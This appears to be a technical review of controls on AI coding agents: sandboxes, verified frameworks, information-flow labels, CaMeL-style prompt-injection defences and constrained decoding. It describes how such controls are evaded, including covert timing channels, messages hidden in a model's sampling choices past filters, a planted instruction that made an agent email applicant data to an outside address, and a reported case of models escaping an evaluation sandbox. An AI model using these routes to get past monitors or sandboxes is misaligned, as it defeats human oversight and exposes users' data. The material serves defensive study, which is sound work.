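| At run time, once per effect | Sandboxes and system-call filters | The proposed mediator |

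If the mediator works as designed, every series of effects it commits is the beginning of a series the specification allows. A hostile driver could still propose nothing or always choose the worst permitted option. The mediator would also enforce any mistakes in the specification, and the guarantee doesn't cover information that leaks through timing.

Hu and colleagues wrote a position paper with no implementation or measurements, so there are no results to compare with those of STELP or TACIT. Nobody yet knows how much the mediator would slow a disk, how often proposals would go out of date before the mediator reached them, or how large its trusted code would grow.

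### When the effects carry too little information

A mediator can check an effect only if the effect carries enough information. Hu and colleagues set three conditions on the effects themselves:

- Each effect has to reveal which operation it belongs to.
- The mediator has to receive every input that the rule depends on, such as the user's permissions.
- It has to be able to group effects by operation and put them in order.

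They set three more requirements for the surrounding system. No effect may bypass the mediator, each effect must have a closed list of possible results, and a program that needs data to survive a crash must request this explicitly.

Disk commands can meet all six conditions. A file system, which turns requests such as "create a folder" into writes to blocks on a disk, fails the conditions on effects if the mediator examines only the block writes. The same write could come from creating, deleting, renaming or corrupting a folder. The writes no longer carry the user's permissions, and those from simultaneous operations arrive mixed together without labels. The mediator would have to reproduce much of the file system to make sense of them. Hu and colleagues conclude that a mediator should work at the level of the specification and never below it. For a file system, this means checking the request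 to create a folder, which requires the mediator to keep its own record of names and contents.

The sales program raises the same difficulty, because a mediator that receives only encrypted network packets cannot distinguish totals from customer rows. A mediator that handles operations such as "email this table to the manager" can compare the recipient with the request. The table's contents are harder to check because the request doesn't state them, and a mediator that recalculated the totals would be doing the program's job. The design suits drivers, where most of a correct command is already in the request, but much of what people ask models to write is useful because they don't know the answer in advance.

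### The Codex sandbox

Operating-system sandboxes ask the simpler question of whether an action is allowed, and companies already use them. A sandbox limits the files and connections that a program can reach while it runs. OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox* describes the default rules for Codex, its coding agent, when someone uses it on a software project:

- Commands may change files in the project folder, except in the subfolders that hold settings for Codex and for the version-control system Git.
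- They may read almost any file on the computer that the user can read.
- They have no network access.

These rules would stop the leaking sales program from connecting to the network, whether the call was written openly in its code, placed in an error handler or contained in text the program assembled as it ran. They would also stop a harmless program from downloading a library until the user granted access.

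The broad permission to read is deliberate because compilers and other tools rely on files outside the project, but it also exposes files that contain passwords or access keys. NVIDIA recommends blocking reads outside the project, but its mandatory controls cover only network access, writes outside the project and changes to configuration files. It also advises supplying secrets in a way that doesn't expose them to the agent.

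The sandbox also can't control what happens to a file after the agent changes it. OpenAI acknowledges that an agent could put malicious code into a software package in the project folder, and that the user's editor might later run that package outside the sandbox. The sandbox would still have worked correctly, because the agent was allowed to change the file. OpenAI relies partly on the model's training to prevent this, although a sandbox is supposed to remove the need to depend on the model's behaviour.

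NVIDIA recommends the stricter approach of sandboxing the whole development environment, including everything it starts. It also recommends using a virtual machine or similar technology so that the sandbox has its own kernel. OpenAI chose not to move Codex's work into a separate environment by default because developers customize their computers, and those setups may be hard to reproduce elsewhere. This makes the agent easier to use but leaves more software outside the sandbox.

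Users can approve actions that the default rules block, but approval has weaknesses too. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex always asks for approval before calling an outside tool if the tool declares the call destructive. This rule doesn't catch destructive calls when the declaration is missing or false. NVIDIA warns that people who get many requests become used to approving them without reading them. For its own staff, OpenAI allows connections to expected destinations, blocks some others and asks for approval only for unfamiliar ones, which should reduce the number of requests.

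### Proving that the framework enforces the rules

The agentic framework is software that sits between the model and the sandbox, receives the model's output and carries out the model's actions. In *Containment Verification*, Moon and Varshney (2026) prove that such a framework enforces its policy whatever the model outputs.

They use Dafny, the language with a built-in verifier that PC3 also used. In the proof, the model is a procedure with no body that may return any value of a type called `Action`. The verifier assumes nothing about which value it returns. Suppose the framework is in state s, receives action a, produces effect e and moves to state s′. If Π is the policy, the theorem establishes that:

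Π(s, a, e, s′) holds at every step, for every sequence of actions

When the model returns a forbidden action, the framework produces no effect, which satisfies the policy. The proof first shows that a simplified version of the framework obeys the policy for every sequence. It then matches each step of the detailed version to a step of the simplified one, so the safety property also holds for the detailed version.

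Moon and Varshney applied this to PocketFlow, a very small framework, using an interface with four kinds of action. The policy let an agent read files only inside its workspace, call only listed tools, and take a limited number of steps. Claude models wrote the specifications and proofs, and Dafny checked each path through the framework in 1.2 to 2.5 seconds. When they compiled the verified code to Python and sent it a mixture of permitted and forbidden actions, the code recorded only permitted effects.

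The theorem assumes that every effect passes through the framework. If one of the actions is "run this Python program", the proof shows that the framework runs generated programs only when the policy permits, but it doesn't cover what those programs do. Moon and Varshney acknowledge that a general command line or code-execution action reduces the guarantee to whatever that action allows. Their method would suit the four operations of the reporting language much better than Python.

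A specification can also pass the verifier without restricting anything. In one experiment, the safety policy template had no field for the sensitive effect of the agent under test. A model that could read the agent's code left the nearest field empty. The policy then held trivially, because the empty field contained nothing that could violate it, and the specification passed all three quality checks. The researchers recommend also checking that each safety rule applies to something the agent can do.

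### Four conditions for an outside control

Dobrin and Chmiel (2026), in *The Unfireable Safety Kernel*, argue that anything that influences an agent can also reach a control inside the agent's own process. They set four conditions for a control that doesn't depend on the agent's cooperation:

- **Separation.** The control runs in its own process, and the agent cannot change its code, settings or stored data.
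- **The only path.** Every consequential action has to pass through the control before it takes effect, and no other route exists.
- **Failing closed.** If the control gives no valid answer, the action does not happen. If the control is missing altogether, the agent does not start.
- **Outside evidence.** Every permitted action leaves a signed record that outsiders can verify, under a key that the control itself does not hold.

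They place methods that constrain generation inside the agent's runtime, along with prompts and output filters. That classification seems too broad for a token mask on an inference server. The engine runs on the provider's machines while the generated program runs elsewhere, and the model affects the engine only through the scores it produces. This meets the separation requirement as long as the agent can't change the grammar. If the agent's software sends a grammar with every request, anything that takes over that software can send a looser one.

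The mask doesn't meet the condition of being the only path, because an agent might run code that the mask never checked, such as a script already on the disk or the output of a model without a mask. The engine also isn't involved when a permitted function runs. A mask can fail closed on a single request if the server discards the output after an error, but it can't stop an agent from starting while the engine is unavailable. It also doesn't produce a signed record by itself.

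A company could fix much of this by refusing to run any program that didn't come from the masked model. The component enforcing this rule would stand between the program and the machine, so it would do more than the mask to meet the conditions. A checkpoint comes closer to meeting them if it runs in its own process and nothing else can start a program. But it approves a program only once, while Dobrin and Chmiel want a decision before each consequential action.

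Dobrin and Chmiel built a service to meet all four conditions and tested it on a system that modifies its own code. An agent designed to escape attempted 1,000 modifications. The service refused all 704 that targeted safety-critical parts and allowed the other 296. The result is encouraging but limited, because they chose the kinds of attack themselves and had not yet commissioned an outside team to attack the service. The test also assumed that the agent couldn't read the operator's signing key. A machine-checked proof covers the decision to refuse requests when the service is failing, but not the code that applies the policy.

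### When the sandbox fails

Those who favour controlling the text can reply that run-time limits are also software, which people misconfigure and attackers break. GitLab, whose platform runs coding agents on customers' projects, calls sandbox rules "easy to get wrong". By default, if its sandbox can't start, the agent's job runs without one and logs a warning, which nobody has a reason to look for if the job finishes normally. A newer setting makes the job fail instead, but GitLab can't guarantee isolation for customers who supply their own software image.

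GitHub made the safer choice for the local sandbox of its Copilot app. A sandboxed command fails if the computer cannot apply the policy, according to ilsoftware.it's *GitHub Copilot aggiunge una sandbox locale*. On Linux, however, the sandbox can't separately restrict local network access for programs that the agent starts.

A correctly configured sandbox may still allow too much. GitLab points out that an agent that takes over a service on the allowlist also gains that service's connections. The kernel can also be faulty. Moon and Varshney cite Copy Fail, a Linux kernel flaw that could give a program greater privileges and went undiscovered for nearly ten years.

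In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped the sandbox of a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Vaughan, a software practitioner, notes that the sandbox allowed network access only through one controlled channel, which was enough for the models to escape. The incident shows that a capable model can escape through a single controlled channel, but it doesn't show that a sandbox without any such channel would have failed.

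### What each layer covers for the other

Moon and Varshney recommend sandboxes alongside their own methods, as do Dobrin and Chmiel. Controls on the text and limits at run time tend to fail for different reasons, so each can contain some of the other's failures.

| Failure | What can still prevent harm |
|---|---|
| A checkpoint misses a disguised network call | A sandbox without network access |
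| An unapproved address appears only at run time | A sandbox that permits only listed addresses |
| The sandbox doesn't start | A language with no network operation |
| The kernel has an exploitable flaw | A language too small to express the attack |
| A permitted change to a file causes harm when another program runs it | A checkpoint that allows writing only to one named report |
| A permitted operation sends the wrong data | Neither layer, unless it also tracks the data |

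Multiplying the failure rates of a checkpoint and a sandbox gives their combined failure rate only if the failures are independent. In that case, a checkpoint that misses one unsafe program in 100 and a sandbox that fails to contain one in 50 would together let through one in 5,000. Ordinary mistakes may be roughly independent, but an attacker looks for a program that defeats both. A shared component also links the failures. If the checkpoint and the sandbox take their permitted addresses from the same file, one wrong entry makes both allow an address they should block.

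How much protection each layer provides depends on the task. The sales program needs no network, so turning the network off prevents a direct upload even if the checkpoint fails. A program that has to send the finished report to a customer needs a connection, and the sandbox can do little more than restrict where the program can connect. Safety then depends much more on which operations the program may use and what it may put into the report.

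## Whether these controls stop data from leaking

Turning off the network stops the sales program from uploading customer data, but the data can still leave in a file that the program is supposed to write. Suppose each row of `sales.csv` also names the customer, and the manager wants a report by region that the company's website publishes every night. A model might write this:

```python
import csv

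totals = {}
with open("sales.csv", newline="") as f:
    for row in csv.DictReader(f):
        label = row["region"] + " " + row["customer"]
        totals[label] = totals.get(label, 0) + float(row["amount"])
with open("report.csv", "w", newline="") as out:
    for label in totals:
        print(label, totals[label], file=out)
```

The program groups sales by region and customer instead of by region alone, so the report contains every customer's name and spending. The program never opens a network connection, but hours later another program that the company trusts copies the report to the website.

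A check for leaks has to establish which data the program used to produce the text it wrote. Excluding a system call only requires establishing that the program never makes it, but that doesn't help here because a safe version of the program would make the same calls on the same files.

### A leak made of permitted steps

The twenty-line syntax-tree checker described earlier accepts this program as it stands. A stricter version that allowed `open` only with fixed arguments would accept it too, because the task needs both files. The other controls do little better:

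| Control | What it examines | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar of the reporting language | Operations and names | Blocks totals by customer but allows `print(sales)` |
| Syntax-tree allowlist | Syntax, libraries and calls | Accepts the program |
| Capability types | The capabilities that the code captures | Accept the program, because it may use both files |
| Sandbox | Files and connections | Allows both files and detects no connection |

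The grammar comes closest to preventing the leak. It allows only the columns `region` and `amount`, so the model can't write a program that totals sales by customer. But it also allows `print(sales)`, which outputs every row. That was harmless while `print` wrote to the manager's own screen, but if the designer redirects `print` to the public report, the same line publishes the whole file. The designer could prevent this by letting `print` accept only the results of `total` and `sum`.

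Odersky and colleagues object to sandboxes for the same reason they object to lists of permitted commands. They argue that data can leak by flowing from one permitted call to another, without crossing the sandbox's boundary.

### Why one run is not enough

Security researchers call the missing property non-interference: a program's public outputs don't depend on its secret inputs. According to *Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties* (2014), most work on information flow starts from a definition that Goguen and Meseguer published in 1982. For a program with public input p and secret input s, it amounts to this:

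output(p, s) = output(p, s′) for every p, s and s′

Suppose the names are secret, while the regions and amounts are public. If someone replaces one customer's name in `sales.csv` and runs the program again, a safe program writes the same report, while the leaking program writes a different one. If the two reports differ, the program leaks, but matching reports don't rule out a leak because the program might leak only certain names.

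The result depends on what the company labels as secret. If the amounts are secret too, even a correct report violates non-interference, because the totals change when the amounts do. Most useful summaries of confidential data have this problem. Non-interference doesn't specify which exceptions to allow, so someone has to decide that the totals may become public, which is called declassification.

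No rule applied to one run at a time can express non-interference exactly. An argument adapted from an example in *Hypercontracts* (2021) shows this with programs that read one secret bit and output one bit. A program that always outputs 0 is safe, and so is one that always outputs 1. Together they can produce all four combinations of secret and output, so a rule that accepts both programs must permit all four. A program that copies the secret to its output leaks it, but produces only two of those combinations, so the rule must accept that program too.

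A run-time monitor that checks only the current run must miss some leaks or stop some safe programs. A checkpoint can analyze pairs of runs because it has the program's text. *Verifying Relational Properties using Trace Logic* (2019) describes a method that can prove non-interference automatically for some programs. Rice's theorem implies that no such method can give the right answer for every program.

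Random choices make comparing two runs harder, because the runs may differ by chance (*Software Verification of Hyperproperties Beyond k-Safety*, 2022). An agent that calls a language model makes such choices all the time. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) therefore compare the probabilities of public outputs. Their definition also allows a secret to affect whether the program finishes. If a program fails to finish 2% of the time with one secret and 4% with another, the probability of any one public result can differ between the two secrets by at most four percentage points, the larger of the two failure rates.

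### Labels and the programs they refuse

Most practical systems attach labels to data instead of comparing runs. A label might record that a value is secret or that it came from an untrusted source. When a program combines two values, the result gets the labels of both. If ℓ(v) is the set of labels on a value v, and P is the set that an output may receive, the rules are:

ℓ(a + b) = ℓ(a) ∪ ℓ(b)

The program may write v only if ℓ(v) ⊆ P

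In the leaking report, `row["customer"]` is marked "secret". Joining it to the region makes `label` secret too. The public report may not contain secret values, so the system stops the program at `print`. The safe version never uses the customer names, so it passes.

Secrets can also spread without being copied. If a program sets a variable to 1 only when a certain name appears in a file, the variable reveals whether the name is there. Labelling systems therefore mark as secret everything the program changes under a condition that depends on secret data. But an unchanged variable can also reveal that the condition was false, and a system that labels only the changes it observes will miss this. Garby and colleagues use a standard remedy, which is to stop the program if code under a secret condition tries to change public data.

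Labels record what might have influenced a value, so they also block some programs that leak nothing. Suppose a program sorts the rows by customer name before adding up all the amounts in whole cents. The sum is the same in any order, but a labelling system may mark it as secret because the order came from secret names. To avoid this, the system would have to account for the fact that order doesn't affect addition, and no system can account for every such fact.

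LIO, the Haskell library that Elba uses, is stricter still. It keeps one label for the whole computation and raises it whenever the program reads restricted data. After reading a customer's name, the program can't write even the word "done" to a public file. Zhou and colleagues describe using a sub-computation to avoid this. It reads the data and returns a sealed result, so the main program's label doesn't change.

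These restrictions help explain why Elba completed far fewer tasks with its rules on. But some of the lost tasks required data flows that no secure policy would allow, so not all the losses were false alarms.

### Computing on secrets without a way to send them

TACIT, the Scala system, restricts the code that handles a secret instead of following the secret through the program. It puts classified data in a container called `Classified`. Agent code can use the container's `map` method to apply a function to the contents, and the result comes back in another container:

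```scala
val rows = readClassified("sales.csv")

rows.map(text => totalByRegion(text))
rows.map(text => { report.write(text); text })
```

The compiler accepts the first use of `map` and rejects the second, because `map` takes only pure functions, which hold no capabilities, and the second function captures `report`. The program as a whole may still write to `report`, but the code that reads the customer rows may not. Odersky and colleagues call this local purity. An ordinary capability type can't make this distinction if it gives the whole program access to both files.

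These controls also prevent some less obvious leaks. The function can't open a new file, because requesting file access requires a capability. Printing a container shows the agent only asterisks, while the user's terminal shows the contents. The agent sees only asterisks because its model may run on another company's servers, in which case any text sent to the model has already left the user's computer. An error message could also contain a secret, so TACIT turns errors into ordinary values that can stay inside a container.

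The protection also applies to the totals. They come from classified rows, so they stay in a container that agent code has no permission to open, and the agent can't publish the correct report either. A company could solve this with a short function, written and reviewed by people, that opens the container, checks that it holds one number for each region, and releases the table. The company would then have to trust that function, because it controls what becomes public.

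In the leak tests described earlier, this container kept every secret out of both models' output. Some tasks, such as summarising a classified incident report or removing names from employee reviews, required the agents to use secret material. For these, the agents passed the text to a second, trusted model on the local machine, and its answers stayed in containers.

The tests checked only the agent's output, so they would not have detected a program that took longer to run when a secret had a certain value. Odersky and colleagues exclude timing from their guarantee.

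### CaMeL

Debenedetti and colleagues designed CaMeL in 2025 to protect agents from planted instructions. One model reads only the user's request and writes a plan in a restricted form of Python. A second model, which has no tools, reads untrusted material such as emails and returns values for the plan to use. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that CaMeL tags each value with its sources and permitted readers. An interpreter passes the tags on as the plan runs and checks them before each tool call. If only the manager may read customers' names, a suitable policy would stop the plan from passing those names to a tool that publishes them.

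Odersky and colleagues reproduce the results that CaMeL's developers reported on the AgentDojo benchmark. In 1,926 trials across two models, one attack succeeded. With o4-mini, CaMeL completed between 62.5% and 81.4% of tasks, depending on the area. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, it completed about half the tasks in three areas but only 1.4% of travel tasks.

Garby and colleagues reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks, with and without its policies. Turning the policies on cut the share of tasks completed from 66.7% to 37.5% with GPT-5.2, and from 70.8% to 37.5% with MiMo-v2.5. None of the 588 attacks in completed runs succeeded with the policies on, but only 5 of 622 succeeded with them off. Even without the policies, keeping untrusted text away from the planning model stopped nearly all of these attacks. The policies matter more for data that leaks through a legitimate plan, which a benchmark of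 planted instructions only partly tests.

Garby and colleagues also found gaps in how CaMeL tracks data:

- It misses the variable that stays unchanged because a secret condition was false.
- Inserting an untrusted value into a piece of text can make the result count as trusted.
- When a plan fails, an ordinary Python loop outside the interpreter tries again. Whether a policy blocked an attempt can depend on a secret, so each attempt may reveal one bit, and repeated attempts can reveal the whole secret.

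According to *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026), CaMeL's developers had already demonstrated two side channels that could leak data from their own system, one of which used errors that an attacker could trigger. They also excluded harm done purely through text, such as a misleading summary, from the system's scope.

Tags can also disappear when one agent passes text to another. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) connected three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked them to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague. The applicant database contained a planted instruction. The coordinating agent treated the database text as untrusted but included it in its request to the messaging agent. The messaging agent treated the whole request as a trusted instruction and emailed the applicants' details to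 an outside address.

The researchers fixed this by sending instructions and untrusted data through separate channels. On their benchmark, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent used it separately, and none with the new method. The applicant attack shows that the problem matters despite the 0.2% rate, because an attacker who knows how the agents are connected can exploit it. The researchers ran CaMeL without any data policies, so the results concern which actions the agents took. A policy on who may read the applicants' details might have blocked the email if the tags had survived the handover.

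Garby and colleagues propose a small language, LLMbda, in which every value carries a label. They used the proof assistant Lean to verify that its interpreter enforces their version of non-interference, even for programs that generate and run new code. To avoid CaMeL's problem with repeated attempts, their agent first practises on artificial data, so its error messages contain no real data. The agent completed 75% of the banking tasks with GPT-5.2, with a margin of error of 19 percentage points. Across three models, 2 of 1,296 attacks succeeded. Both were on a task in which the user asked the agent to follow payment instructions in a file that the attacker had replaced.

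The agent's performance depends partly on an exception called endorsement, which lets generated code mark a particular value as trusted. Without endorsement, the share of tasks completed fell from 75.0% to 62.5% with Qwen3.7-plus and from 64.6% to 54.2% with MiMo-v2.5. Endorsement changes only whether a value is treated as trusted, so it doesn't make secret data public. Reviewers can also see endorsements in the code and question them.

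### Timing and other hidden channels

Butler Lampson's 1973 paper *A Note on the Confinement Problem* explains why leaks are hard to prevent. A customer gives private data to a service program and wants to be sure that the program can't pass it to the program's owner. Even if files and messages are blocked, the program could hide information in the customer's bill, or vary how heavily it uses the computer so that another program can measure the difference. Lampson called the second kind of channel covert because it isn't intended to carry information.

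The sales program could use its running time in the same way. It might finish in one second if a certain company is a customer and in two seconds if it isn't. Anyone who can see how long the job took can then tell whether the company is a customer, even if the report is correct. If an observer can distinguish T different running times, each run can reveal up to log₂ T bits. Releasing every report at the same hour and hiding the job's running time can close this channel, but memory use, disk activity and error counts may also reveal information.

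A fail-closed check that runs while the program handles real data can itself leak a little information. If the check stops the program because of a secret value, an observer can infer something about that value. The definition that Garby and colleagues use allows this, as most such definitions do. Leaking one bit is rarely serious by itself, but CaMeL's loop shows why the number of attempts needs a limit.

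### Can a filter inspect the output?

A company could also inspect the finished report for customer data before publishing it. Searching for the names would catch the leaking program above, but it would miss names that a hostile program had encoded, for example in the wording of a written commentary.

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2026) prove in *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* that some hidden messages can get past any practical filter. They hide a time-lock puzzle in the random choices a model makes as it writes. Such a puzzle is quick to create but takes a long series of steps to solve, even with many computers. The text looks ordinary to anyone who doesn't solve the puzzle, but a recipient with enough time can solve it and recover the message.

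They prove two main results:

- Some models have harmful prompts that no filter running much faster than the model can distinguish from harmless ones.
- For any model, one can construct another whose harmful outputs no efficient filter can distinguish from the original's ordinary outputs, even if the filter runs for longer than the model. In this case harm means whatever a recipient with much more time could extract.

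Both results assume that time-lock puzzles exist, which cryptographers widely believe but haven't proved. The first also requires harmless prompts to vary enough to conceal a message. The proofs show that someone could build such models, not that existing models behave this way.

Ball and colleagues also tested existing filters on 1,097 prompts designed to elicit harmful answers. Llama Guard 2 let through 34% of them, and between 66% and 88% after the researchers applied simple encodings. These results show that small filter models miss disguised text, but the experiments did not test the theorems or involve code.

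The researchers' conclusion that filters outside a model can't make it safe is too broad for the code checks described here. They acknowledge that an output filter is trivial to build when harm is easy to recognise, and a checker can easily recognise a call that isn't on its allowlist. Their result applies to judging whether free text conceals a secret. It has much less force if the report can contain only a fixed table of correct totals, because a hostile program can then vary almost nothing in the report to hide data.

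### Limiting the size and audience of outputs

A company that can't exclude every hidden message can still limit how much information each one carries. An output with N possible values reveals at most log₂ N bits, however the program encodes the data, so a yes-or-no answer reveals at most one bit.

Suppose the report has four regions in a fixed order, and each total is a whole number of thousands from 0 to 999. The report then has 1,000⁴ possible values:

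log₂(1,000⁴) ≈ 40 bits

Each weekly report can carry about five characters of ordinary text. A list of 2,000 customers with 20-character names takes about 320,000 bits uncompressed, so a hostile program would need about 8,000 reports, or more than 150 years, to send it all. A 3,000-character page of free-form commentary could hold up to 150 of the names.

FIDES, another system that labels data, has an option based on this reasoning. Garby and colleagues describe the option as letting values with few possibilities, such as true or false, pass a policy because they can have only limited influence. FIDES's developers left the option off in their tests, so those tests don't show how many extra tasks it would allow. Garby and colleagues object that when such a value passes, nobody can tell a harmless release from a real leak.

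The limit also doesn't account for how sensitive each bit is. One bit is enough to reveal whether a particular person is a customer of a debt-advice service. Leaks add up over repeated runs, so a company has to restrict how often someone can run new versions of a program on the same data.

Restricting who receives the report also helps. If only the manager receives it, and she is entitled to read the customer rows, the names in it haven't leaked. She can then approve publication as a separate step. She would notice names printed in full but probably not data hidden in a code, so a fixed format is still useful.

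The company can also remove customers' names before the program runs. A program that receives only regions and amounts can't publish names, whatever code the model writes. The amounts may still identify someone, because the total for a region with one customer is that customer's spending. The function that releases the report could leave out such regions if it gets each region's customer count from a trusted source, not from the generated program.

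## How constraints change what the model writes

A fixed report format leaves a malicious program little room to hide data, but it also restricts legitimate programs. Researchers disagree about how much harm such restrictions do. Some argue that a token mask makes a model more likely to write programs it would otherwise rarely write, while others find that masking does no harm in a fair comparison.

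### A permitted opening with few permitted endings

A mask admits a token if at least one valid program can follow it, however unlikely the model is to write that program. Suppose a company forbids network calls, and a model asked for a sales report has two ways to begin:

- Opening A defines a function called `upload_report`. The model picks it with probability 0.9 but would then make a network call 99% of the time, so only 1% of its continuations are valid.
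- Opening B defines a function called `print_report`. The model picks it with probability 0.1, and all its continuations are valid.

The mask allows both openings because a function name does nothing by itself, so the model still starts with A 90% of the time. When the model reaches the network call, the engine blocks it, and the model has to finish the `upload_report` function without uploading anything.

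Now suppose the company lets the model write freely and discards every program that breaks the rule. Valid programs that start with A have a probability of 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009, and those that start with B have a probability of 0.1. The share of valid programs that start with A is:

0.009 / (0.009 + 0.1) ≈ 0.08

About 8% of the valid programs the model writes freely start with A, compared with 90% of those it writes under the mask. The mask still guarantees that every program obeys the rule, but it distorts which of the permitted programs the company gets.

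*Grammar-Aligned Decoding* (Park, Wang and colleagues, 2024) shows that a mask can make a model fail at a task it usually gets right. When asked for a string of zeros and ones ending in 1, Mixtral-8x7B produced one about 90% of the time. This fell to 30% under a grammar mask that allowed any five-digit string starting with 1 but only `00000` among those starting with 0, because whenever the model began with 0, it had to write four more zeros.

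Some servers save time by having a small model draft several tokens for the main model to check. *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic* (2026) proves that this method has the same bias when combined with a mask.

### Correcting the distortion

Park and colleagues gave the name grammar-aligned decoding to the task of producing valid outputs in the same proportions as the model would if it wrote freely. The correct probability for token t after text w is:

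Q(t | w) ∝ p(t | w) × c(w, t)

Here c(w, t) is the probability that the model, writing freely from that point, would produce a valid program. In the example, c is 0.01 for A and 1 for B. A mask in effect rounds every c above zero up to 1. Nobody can compute c exactly in practice, because it requires adding up the probabilities of all possible continuations.

Discarding invalid programs and trying again gives the right proportions without computing c. If the model writes a valid program with probability P, this takes 1/P attempts on average, or about nine in the example. A checkpoint that discards rejected programs and repeats the same request does exactly this, so it avoids the distortion. But it becomes very slow when valid programs are rare. According to *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025), this slowness led to constrained decoding.

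Park and colleagues proposed a compromise called ASAp. It starts as an ordinary mask, with every c set to 1. After each output, it adds up the probability that the mask removed and lowers its estimates of c to match. The estimates converge on the true values with enough outputs, but this can be slow. In tests with Mistral-7B, results on some problems had barely improved after 2,000 outputs. ASAp gave 1,588 correct answers on one programming problem, compared with 12 for the plain mask, but on another it gave 69, compared with 363 for the mask. The two methods solved nearly the same set of problems overall.

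A newer method does the slow work in advance. Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Parser Already Knows*, collect 1,000 unconstrained outputs for each grammar and train a small statistical model on them. From the parser's state and the candidate token, it predicts whether the output will end up valid. Their system, SHIM, uses this prediction in place of c. They compared the average time per output, again with a version of Mistral-7B:

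| Method | Short logic formulas | Database queries |
|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 3.4 seconds | 5.2 seconds |
| Plain mask | 3.0 seconds | 3.9 seconds |
| ASAp | 16.6 seconds | 80.4 seconds |
| SHIM, simple version | 2.5 seconds | 4.8 seconds |

The ASAp figure for database queries makes the method look better than it should, because the researchers had to simplify one grammar before ASAp would finish. With the full grammar, a single output took about 84 minutes. SHIM's simple version reproduced the model's own proportions at least as closely as the plain mask on 12 of 14 logic grammars, and more closely on three of four database queries. Özgü and colleagues did not measure whether the outputs were correct.

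Engineers can also train the model to suit the grammar. *GrammarRL* (2026) reports that this improved results on three tasks by an average of 9.8 points over a plain mask, with no extra overhead when the model is in use. This training requires access to the model's weights, so a customer who rents a model can't do it.

These corrections bring the output closer to what the model would have written among the permitted programs, but they don't add security. They are useful if the model is competent and honest. If the model is hostile, they would restore the attacker's preferences among the programs the rule permits.

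### How much a mask has to remove

A mask can distort the output badly only if the model would often break the rule without it. Running the model many times gives a rough estimate of how often it would, but can miss rare violations. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) computes upper and lower bounds that are certain to contain the true rate.

BEAVER builds a tree of possible outputs. At each step it takes the most probable unfinished text, runs the model once, and adds a branch for every possible next token. It tests finished outputs against the rule. If P is the probability that the unconstrained model obeys the rule on a given prompt, then at any moment:

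L ≤ P ≤ U

L is the total probability of the finished outputs that obey the rule, and U is 1 minus the total probability of those that break it. The gap between L and U is the total probability of the outputs still undecided, and it shrinks as the tree grows.

BEAVER can check any deterministic rule, but it works faster when a partial program can break the rule irreversibly, because it can then reject every continuation of that program at once. A mask can enforce the same kind of rule. In one example, a user asks for a list of files, and the rule forbids deleting files, changing permissions or opening the password file. The probability that the model starts with the deletion command is 0.12, and the probability that it starts with the permissions command is 0.05. BEAVER rejects both immediately, so U, the upper bound on the probability that the model follows the rule, is 0.83. After BEAVER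 follows the most likely harmless commands to the end, the lower bound, L, is 0.58. A mask for this rule would therefore have to remove between 17% and 42% of what the model would write.

P, the probability that the model obeys the rule without a mask, also limits the distortion. A mask only removes competing tokens, so it never lowers the probability of a valid program. If generation always finishes, the masked outputs and the model's own valid outputs must therefore share at least P of their total probability, and the probability of any outcome can differ between them by at most 1 − P. For a model that obeys the rule 99.9% of the time, the distortion can't exceed 0.1 percentage points. In the example with two openings, P is only 0.109, so the limit allows the large distortion there.

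Wadhwa and colleagues tested five open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters on completing C and C++ code. Each of the 300 prompts stopped just before a line known to be insecure and included instructions meant to provoke bad behaviour. Depending on the model, BEAVER showed that completions would break a scanner's rules more than 10% of the time on 97 to 155 prompts, and would follow them at least 90% of the time on only 19 to 59. The remaining prompts were undecided. A mask enforcing those rules would have removed a lot of output, though the prompts were much more hostile than ordinary requests.

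Each prompt took about two minutes, for completions of at most 32 tokens. Longer completions take more computation, so BEAVER can't yet produce useful limits for a program as long as the sales report. BEAVER also needs the model's token probabilities, which many providers don't release in full. Even a high P wouldn't make a mask unnecessary, because P applies to one prompt and a planted instruction changes the prompt. Moon and Varshney similarly distinguish limits on what a model is likely to write from a guarantee about what the surrounding software will carry out.

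### Whether the prompt or the mask does the damage

Many reports of lost quality compare a model that answers freely with one required to use a format such as JSON. The second case adds both a format instruction in the prompt and a mask that enforces it. In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) separated the two effects by running ten models on the same prompts with and without a mask. The table gives the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with free answers on science, maths and logic questions.

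| Model | Prompt asks for a format | Same prompts with a mask |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3-3B | −3.4 | −4.8 |
| OLMo3-7B | −3.5 | −6.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | −6.6 | −8.7 |
| Nemotron3-Nano | −4.9 | −4.3 |
| OLMo3.1-32B | −0.9 | −2.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | −5.8 | −8.0 |
| GPT-5-nano | −5.2 | −8.0 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | +2.5 | −15.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +1.2 | +1.6 (JSON only) |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | +2.5 | +4.3 (JSON only) |

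In a direct comparison, asking for the format in the prompt lowered the open models' scores by 3.9 points on average, and the mask lowered them by another 1.6. Three of the four closed models lost nothing when the prompt asked for a format, which suggests that better training can eliminate the loss from prompting.

GPT-5.4-nano's average accuracy barely fell with a mask for JSON, but its accuracy on maths problems fell by 59 points with a mask for XML. Lee and colleagues describe this as a fault specific to that model. Still, it shows that good results with a provider's JSON mode don't guarantee good results with a custom grammar for programs. All four closed models are also small or fast versions, so the figures provide little evidence about their developers' strongest models.

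Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding: Harmful or Beneficial?*, defend masking more strongly. They tested eleven open models with up to 32 billion parameters and found that, with the same prompt and format, masked models did as well as unmasked ones or better. They also offer a proof. If y is a correct answer that obeys the rule, and Zₜ is the total probability of the permitted tokens at step t, then the masked probability of y is:

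q(y) = p(y) / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … ) ≥ p(y)

No Z is greater than 1, so dividing by them can't make a correct answer less likely.

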